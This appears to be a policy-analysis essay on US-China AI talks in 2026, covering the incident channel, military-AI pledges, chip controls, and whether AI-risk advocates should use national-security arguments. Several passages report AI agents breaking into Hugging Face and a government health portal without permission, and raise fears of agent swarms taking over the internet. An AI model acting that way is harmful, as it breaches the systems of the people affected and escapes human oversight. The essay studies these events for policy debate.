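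The American and Chinese accounts from September differ only in what they call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. The difference could matter if "super intelligence" came to mean only the most advanced systems, because the channel in the American account would then cover fewer accidents than the channel in the Chinese one. So far, Trump has used the term as a new word for AI.

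The larger gap is that neither account defines an incident. Stan (2026) points out the White House's omission in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. At the September talks, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to decide which incidents qualify.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quoted experts on what might lead the two countries to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should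 reach the two leaders quickly.

Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. Framing AI as a race with China could therefore weaken the channel even if no one in Washington opposed it. If Congress or the president rejected mandatory reporting on the grounds that regulation would help China win, American officials could have a working channel but too little information to share through it.

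The November accounts differ more, and Bessent's own descriptions of the military agreement are inconsistent. In remarks that The Straits Times quoted, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that a human had to be involved in launching a major operation. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then selected its own targets, that would satisfy the last version but not the first.

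Xi's reported words don't show which version is right. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that he called for AI to remain under human control, but the passage does not mention weapons or military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said China's armed forces want AI precisely so they can act faster than an adversary.

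Trump announced the joint guardrails at a press conference on November 20, joking that super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that the White House had not said what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

### Whether the November round took place

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

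Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November, with named delegations and an agenda, or an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the summit as the promised round, in which case the dialogue's record consists of one session within a trade negotiation and part of a leaders' meeting. No text on the incident channel seems to have followed either.

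Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA before the summit that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The talks may have met that goal, but outsiders have no minutes or joint statement to judge by.

### Chip restrictions in the week of the summit

The November 16 rule on overseas access to chips took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). If tighter controls made China unwilling to discuss AI at all, Xi had an obvious chance to refuse that day.

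He instead met Trump at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, and hugged him. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting did not mention chip controls. Xi said only that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately. The account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

The new restriction did not stop the talks, but it may have made them less productive. If Washington had waited a month to impose it, China might have agreed to a written text on military AI or sent a technical delegation, though nobody has reported such an offer. The rule also followed the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, so it isn't evidence of what a restriction based only on the idea of an AI race with China would have done.

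China may be responding to American hostility by keeping its promises in stages, which a summit readout would not show. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that his country had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. This leaves China something to withhold if the United States gets tougher, as growing numbers in both parties in Congress want. Shen was talking about the relationship in general, but an AI agreement carried out this way would probably start small, so American hostility could limit cooperation even if China never walked out.

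Chip licences may also be losing value as something to trade for restraint. Bessent said on November 20 that there was a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. Asia Times (2026) described a Chinese consensus that more controls would only push companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent and the Chinese commentators both have reasons to play down the effects of controls, so the orders are better evidence than their comments. But the orders are only for the H200, and China might value the more advanced Blackwell highly.

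Unofficial contact has suffered more visibly. In July 2026 a bipartisan delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first such trip in seven years. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that China's biggest technology companies would not meet the delegation, although officials, diplomats and think-tank experts did. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, said that failing to get those meetings was "itself a data point".

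The commission had urged Congress in 2024 to fund a Manhattan-style project for AGI, and its visit coincided with an American accusation that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had improperly used Anthropic's models. A company could easily have concluded that a meeting would only provide material for another accusation. Analysts attributed the refusals to Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy, which suggests that government policy mattered as much as the companies' own grievances. The commission, which advises Congress, learned less about Chinese AI than it had hoped.

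### Hostility in Congress and Bessent's change of position

Members of Congress responded to Xi's September visit with criticism that was mostly about issues other than the AI talks. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News described objections from both parties. Mitch McConnell and three other Republican senators pressed for arms sales and aid to Taiwan. Democrats wanted Trump to confront Xi over China's support for Iran, which was at war with the United States. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a video that called Xi the world's biggest opponent of freedom and liberty.

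Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called Xi a brutal and oppressive dictator and said he would have advised against inviting him for such a lavish visit. But he hoped Trump would make some progress with Xi on trade and AI. Chuck Schumer warned against weaker chip controls but said the United States could both keep its lead and adopt guardrails.

Even Wicker, a severe China hawk, evidently could despise Xi's government and still want results on AI. None of the members quoted in the report asked Trump to cancel the dialogue. But they spoke before anyone knew its terms, and it is much easier to express a vague hope for progress than to support a particular concession.

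Bessent is the clearest individual example. In April he accused Bernie Sanders of letting foreigners tell Americans how to regulate AI. By the September summit he was negotiating the incident channel with He Lifeng, and in November he became the main public source for what Trump and Xi had agreed on military AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on maintaining relations with China, even though his department helped write the November chip rule.

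His position changed less than this suggests, since neither an alert system nor an exchange of testing methods gives China any say over American rules. The military agreement comes closer to doing so, because it would restrain American commanders if it were binding, but Bessent presented it as separate from competition. He still said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

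Bessent's job may be part of the explanation, because he was in charge of relations with Beijing and had to produce a dialogue once Trump had agreed to one in May. Either way, he saw AI as a race while he negotiated, restricted chips and warned about Chinese models. His case contradicts the idea that people who see AI as a race will refuse to talk. It doesn't show whether he would have sought a stronger agreement if he had cared less about the lead.

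### Other explanations for the talks

American officials treated AI as a competition with China under both presidents, so this rivalry can't by itself explain why some meetings achieved more than others. The AI incidents of mid-2026, the trade truce and the relationship between the leaders are more plausible explanations because they all varied. The table compares these factors with the results, including the 2025 summit that led to no AI dialogue.

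| Meeting | Publicly known break-ins by AI agents | Trade truce | Warm relations between leaders | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No | No | No | Exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | No | No | No | Nuclear pledge |
| South Korea, October 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No official dialogue |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dialogue and incident channel |
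| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unwritten promises |

**AI incidents.** Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted the talks, but it plausibly explains their focus on incidents. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which showed that such accidents could cross borders. Incidents may also explain Trump's change of tone. In September, according to ChinaTechNews, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By November he was promising joint guardrails, after a series of US technology outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

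Trump's explanation in September is the most direct evidence in this record that seeing AI as a race can limit an agreement, because it comes from the person who decides. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he wanted to leave super intelligence (SI) "exactly where it is". He still believed in a race when he promised guardrails in November. At the same press conference, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Fear of AI, or of being blamed for the next outage, may have outweighed that belief.

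The two governments' trade arrangements can account for much of the timing of their AI dialogue. In September, they announced the dialogue alongside a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, and they extended their trade truce by two months. The truce gave trade officials regular meetings and a reason to avoid a public failure. China had also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire in late November. However, the two governments made a pledge in 2024 without these arrangements, and the first months of the truce produced no AI dialogue.

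**The leaders' relationship.** In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Alicia Garcia Herrero stresses that China needs Trump's help against further export controls, which would explain why Xi was so friendly days after the latest ones. Friendship probably made the meetings easier to arrange, but it isn't required for an agreement. Biden called Xi a dictator in 2023 and got the nuclear pledge a year later. An agreement that depends on two men is also fragile, since Trump leaves office in January 2029.

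**China's unwillingness to slow down.** In May, the Chinese foreign ministry wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of developing and managing AI for good. Neither the ministry nor Xi called for slower development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

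If McGuire is right, a limit on frontier AI would have failed even if American politicians had stopped talking about a race. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead. Chinese officials who believed this would probably suspect that any proposed limit was meant to hold China back. Still, it is an inference that China would have refused, because no published account describes an American offer to slow down, and Trump had ruled one out before Xi could respond.

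### Why only small agreements got through

Every agreement on record concerns a danger both countries share, and none would require either to give up a capability it was using. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

Werbach described this boundary in November 2025, before the Trump administration had held any AI talks with China. He expected cooperation on catastrophic accidents and perhaps on methods of testing models. He doubted that either country would give up AI that finds unknown software flaws or manipulates people, because armies and spies want those abilities even though they fear them in a rival's hands. The 2026 talks have so far stayed within the boundary he described. He also suggested cooperation on open-source AI and on governments' use of algorithms,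 but neither subject appears in the main announcements from the summits.

American officials deliberately set some of the boundaries of the talks. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump also does not want to share the American lead with China. Both positions are consistent with an approach that permits warnings but excludes limits on AI capability.

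But the same pattern would appear if the frame had no effect. Governments that distrust each other usually start with agreements that commit them to little, on any subject, and Sisson told VOA that even a modest one could provide a foundation for later cooperation. A cap on development would also be hard to verify. Since all these explanations predict an incident channel and no cap, the absence of a cap doesn't favour one over another.

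Comparing the two administrations gives little support to the claim that rivalry obstructs agreements. Werbach writes that Biden's officials saw AI as a race the United States could lead but might never finish, while Trump's think the country can and should win it. If stronger belief in a winnable race prevented modest agreements, Trump should have achieved less than Biden. Trump has announced more, but his military agreement appears in neither government's written accounts, while Biden's one substantive pledge appears in both. AI was also more capable and more obviously dangerous by 2026, so the two administrations did not face the same problem.

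Six meetings between the two governments, several of them part of a single negotiation, are too few to measure how much the rivalry frame limited what they could agree on. But they do show that the United States can reach some AI agreement with China while committed to winning, which is enough to reject the strong version of the claim. In their accounts of the talks, the governments don't mention a larger draft that officials dropped, so those accounts are not evidence that the frame blocked one.

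The next chance for a written agreement was the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet again. A shared definition of an incident would not require either country to give up any capability. If they could not agree on even that, the reason would more likely be poor organisation or distrust than the pressure to compete in AI.

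## Whether AI-risk advocates can use national-security arguments

Many officials in Washington worry more about China than about runaway AI, so people who want limits on dangerous AI often argue from national security. This makes officials more likely to listen. But the same argument can support either a faster race or a joint slowdown, so an official who accepts it may not reach the conclusion the advocate intended.

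### Three messages

Advocates use "national security" to make three claims. The *lead message* is that China will win unless the United States stays ahead. The *hazard message* is that advanced AI itself endangers the country, whoever builds it. The *shared-danger message* is that the United States and China face the same danger, so each has a reason to help the other avoid it.

| Message | Policies it supports | Likely effect on race dynamics |
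|---|---|---|
| Lead | Chip controls, more data centres, faster military adoption, fewer rules for American developers | Increases them |
| Hazard | Compulsory testing, protection against theft, incident reporting, limits on who can buy advanced chips | Depends on whether people fear losing control of AI or fear AI in Chinese hands |
| Shared danger | An incident channel, joint safety research, verified limits | Reduces them, if each government believes that the other is worried too |

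Of the national-security arguments, the claim that the United States must keep its lead over China does the most to speed up a race. In models of AI races, it raises both enmity and the apparent value of winning, and each makes competitors take more risks. Some advocates still use it to argue for caution, on the theory that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind.

Warning officials that AI is dangerous can either weaken or strengthen their desire to beat China. An official who expects developers to lose control of AI has less reason to want to win the race, while one who fears a Chinese superweapon has more. Many supporters of a chip ban in the American Compass poll combined these two fears.

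The argument that AI is a shared danger depends on what Beijing believes. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. In September his minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused hostile forces of using AI for propaganda against China and named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cyber threats. A Chinese official who agrees that AI is a security danger may therefore mean American AI.

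### Two strategies for people who expect a decisive winner

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) combined the message that the United States must keep its lead in AI with the message that AI is hazardous, and it was widely read in Washington. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said that a lead of only months could be decisive. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise non-interference and a share of the benefits, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

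The weak point is that the United States races as hard as it can until it makes the offer, and China has every reason to do the same. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to be a formidable adversary if it mobilised. If neither country pulls clearly ahead, the United States never reaches the point of making the offer.

He also called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's size at over $1.5 billion. He may believe what he wrote in the essay, but he can profit from the expansion whether or not a deal with China follows.

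*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, also assumes that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power. As Amadori and colleagues note, they compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They concluded that no rival would wait for another country to gain that much power. A country that tried to get there alone should expect sabotage, beginning with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and perhaps ending with attacks on its data centres. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it could deter both the United States and China from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

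They paired deterrence with policies to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and to strengthen American production of chips and drones.

A China hawk would accept an argument for restraint based on the threat of sabotage more readily than one based on trust, because it assumes the worst of Beijing. The more a country stands to gain from superintelligence, the stronger its rival's motive to stop it. But each government would have to know when the other was close to superintelligence, which is much harder than spotting a missile silo. A government that feared sabotage could also hide its data centres, in which case the threat would produce secrecy instead of restraint. Officials could adopt the proposals on chips and drones and ignore the rest.

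### Anthropic's case for chip controls and a slower pace

Anthropic has used all three messages. In early 2025 its chief executive argued that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek made chip controls more important than ever (Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). In December, Tarun Chhabra, who had advised Biden's White House on technology before joining Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead (Chhabra, 2025). In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, one with democracies far ahead and one with the Chinese Communist Party close behind, and asked policymakers to tighten controls on computing power.

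In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and he called the MATCH and AI Overwatch Acts a good first step. The essay also proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block models that failed.

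Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join the coalition by meeting its standards. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, objected that he treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies isolating themselves from autocracies. But Anthropic had also floated the broader idea that month of a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

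On July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter did not commit anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

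OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Endorsing it was relatively easy because it asked the government to help every company at once. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to its rivals, a problem that Axios compared to the prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

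Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and asked companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

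1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, if they can verify compliance.

In the essay's section on China, Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore wanted to restrict China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access, and prevent the theft of models. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thought these measures could widen the American lead over three to five years.

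Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is shorter than that. CAISI put the best Chinese model about eight months behind in the spring, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lag at six or seven months. If American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, they gain little more than half of the one year. Wider controls might provide the rest, but probably only after the danger he describes has arrived.

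ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models, papers and methods and would have less to copy. It estimates that without this help, Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument. If they are right, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead without falling behind.

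Controls that stopped Chinese companies from copying American work would widen the American lead, but they could also make a unilateral slowdown riskier, because those companies would lose less when American work slowed.

### What officials kept and what they dropped

Critics warn that governments adopt the hawkish part of a security argument and drop the safety part. The best evidence is the Biden-era chip controls, which the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the computing power it needs. Researchers concerned about AI risk had developed that idea as a way to oversee any large developer, but the US government's best-known use of it was against China.

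Biden also used national-security powers to regulate AI at home. His 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report large training runs and share safety test results. Trump revoked the order, but his administration kept many of the chip controls and continued to talk about a race with China.

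The same thing may have happened to Anthropic in June 2026. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified security concerns. Amodei had been telling officials that such models were tools of national strategic importance, and the government treated them that way. But the models' abilities would probably have attracted the agencies' attention whatever he said.

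Reactions to his September essay were just as selective. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX generally supported it but did not address its proposals on China, TVN24 reported. Trump dismissed the call to slow down and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, takes this criticism further and blames AI companies and safety organisations as well as the government. It argues that these groups use both the arms race and speculative "existential" risks to decide for themselves how much danger the public should accept. The result, which the paper calls "safety revisionism", is that companies borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but define them more loosely, so the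 armed forces can adopt AI that established standards would reject. Unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure would give China more weaknesses to exploit.

Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later founded modern risk analysis. Although Starr worked during an arms race and supported the use of the bomb, he thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and public institutions should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A 10% chance of a disaster that killed everyone would mean 100,000 expected deaths per million, as many as Starr's limit would allow over a thousand years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate a risk that large.

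Many safety advocates would reject the claim that existential risks are speculative, but they could still accept the point about who decides. Amodei's proposal for outside tests and government powers partly addresses that point.

There are two replies to the general objection. First, officials have not reliably kept the hawkish measures either. The Trump administration repealed Biden's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and approved H200 sales to China. Second, a president can revoke any predecessor's executive order, whatever argument produced it, so the revocation of Biden's order may be better evidence of the weakness of executive orders than of the weakness of national-security arguments.

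### Distrust in China

Chinese commentators responded to the half of Amodei's essay about China. The Standard reports that Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI and excluding China from global governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that scaremongering and confrontation would only disrupt that governance. Anthropic's earlier call for a pause also met suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

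The Chinese government gives up almost nothing by publishing an editorial, and distrust of Anthropic did not prevent the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, which took place eight days after the essay appeared. A large American lead could be a greater problem than an offensive essay. Bauschard argues that Beijing might see such a lead as a sign that its time to act is running out, and he cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders could then act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, although Beijing already wanted self-reliance.

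Supporters of controls reply that a lead gives the United States leverage. Bessent said in May that a protocol on AI safety was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that sets the pace for both countries.

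In November, by contrast, Amodei (2026) supported coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Permanent controls may buy time but provide no leverage, and trading them away gives up some of that time. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites both time and leverage as reasons to extend the American lead. A government can pursue both for a while, but when it negotiates, it has to choose how much of each it wants.

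### Whether a lead buys time or speed

A country can also use its lead to go faster. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, when Amodei called for a slower race. Amodei describes his company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages competitors to race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission.

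American companies had a lead for years after the 2022 controls and did not slow down. Amodei argues that they would have gained little by slowing down, because studying the safety of 2023's models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. His point is fair for research on the models themselves, but it doesn't apply to laws, inspection methods or talks with China, which take years and could have begun earlier.

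AI companies have recently accepted some delay. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But both companies acted voluntarily after a frightening summer, and nothing obliges a company to do so again.

Campaigning to protect the American lead could also cancel the safety benefit of that lead. *Racing to the Precipice* models the leader's safety level, when capabilities are public, as its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the American lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls doubled only the lead, to 0.4, the safety level would rise to 1. If the controls and the campaign for them also doubled enmity, to 0.8, it would stay at 0.5. The enmity that matters here is the laggard's, because a laggard that can't bear to lose will take more risk to win. So advocates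 have to consider how Beijing will see a campaign for controls, as well as how Congress will.

### Whether anyone could use the prize

Max Tegmark of MIT, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the lead message entirely. In 2024 he responded to Amodei's idea of an alliance of democracies by arguing that the contest to build AGI is a suicide race, because everyone loses if anyone builds a system that nobody can control. Bauschard finds a related contradiction in the September essay, in which Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but then assumes that the Chinese government could use it for conquest.

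Amodei argues that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI, and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The argument is consistent because both outcomes are bad for the United States. Its assumption that American companies are "carefully preventing" a loss of control is weaker, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

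Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled a two-player race that includes this danger. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model, which has four variables: the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these variables, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

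The newspaper thinks that Amodei assumes the last of these outcomes in his essay. In the model, a laggard stops racing to catch up when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut. If the model is right, evidence about accidents would be more useful than another round of chip controls. Yet the newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

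### Chip-location checks as verification

The chip tracking in the Chip Security Act is a security measure that could help the United States compete with China and also support an international agreement. Inspectors might use similar technology to verify a limit on computing power.

A simple check of a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, which cuts the distance to roughly 1,000 kilometres. Replies to several computers narrow the location further. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

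Inspectors who knew how many chips were at each location could estimate a site's computing power, but not what it was being used for. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei takes the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but those talks limited missiles, which satellites could count. Location checks would suit a cap on large clusters of chips much better than a cap on the rate of progress.

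American-designed checks built into chips would cover only the chips that contain them, so if export controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei, the checks will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. China would also want to inspect American data centres, and it already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for chip tracking. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a device designed to enforce an embargo as a neutral way to verify a treaty.

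American and Chinese engineers could work out together how to verify a limit before either government agrees to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and write guidelines for rapid AI progress. That would give both governments a usable option later without requiring either to slow down now.

### What became law or policy

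The table follows the main proposals that had a national-security argument behind them, up to early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main message | Safety duties for American developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Lead | None | In force, though presidents have tightened and loosened them |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Hazard | Reports on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
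| AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, 2026 | Lead | None | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
| Amodei's testing law, June 2026 | Hazard | Outside tests, with a power to block models | Not enacted |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Mixed | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed, but voluntary |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Shared danger | None | Agreed, but without a public definition of an incident |

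At the federal level, restrictions on China became binding more often than duties on American developers did. Amodei asked for both in June. In November he was still offering an "early outline" of a safety law, but by December the chip bills he supported were close to passing. The two kinds of proposal were in separate bills, so Congress could pass one without the other.

The most durable safety requirements for AI developers came from the states. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about their safety practices. State legislatures don't set policy toward China, and supporters of these laws argued mainly that AI could harm the public. Evidently, advocates can sometimes get a law passed without appealing to rivalry with China.

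Lobbying could explain the federal pattern just as well as the choice of message does. Chip controls hurt a few companies and their foreign customers, while compulsory testing would affect every leading American developer. A testing law might have failed even if nobody had mentioned China. The hazard message has also had some success in Washington. In June Amodei welcomed an executive order by Trump that gave the government a somewhat larger role in AI. The order came after Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Amodei's company, had shown how dangerous AI could be to computer security.

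### When the argument is least likely to feed a race

No study has compared advocates' messages by their effect on policy, so the conditions below are inferences from the models and cases.

Advocates probably do the least harm when they cite what AI systems have done, because comparing the two countries' progress gives each a reason to hurry. A swarm of agents that attacks companies without being told to is alarming whichever country is ahead, and it gives Chinese officials a reason to worry about their own developers.

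It should also help to make the restriction on China and the duty on American developers depend on each other in a single bill. Congress could, for instance, fund stronger enforcement of chip controls only if companies with the largest data centres accepted outside tests. Opponents could still remove the tests, but they would have to do it openly, and the bill's backers could then withdraw their support.

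Those who want a lead in order to gain time should say in advance how they will use that time. A company could commit to delaying its next model by a certain number of months once it was far enough ahead, and name the tests the model would have to pass. Without such a commitment, arguing for a lead in order to slow down later produces the same policy as simply arguing for a lead.

Controls are less likely to harden the rivalry if Washington says what China could do to get them lifted. China hawks would find this hard to accept, since many of them want the controls to be permanent. Almost everyone would find reciprocal inspection hard to accept, because American companies would have to let foreigners inspect their data centres too. An advocate who asks only for inspections in China is still arguing for keeping America's lead, and Chinese officials will probably see the request that way.
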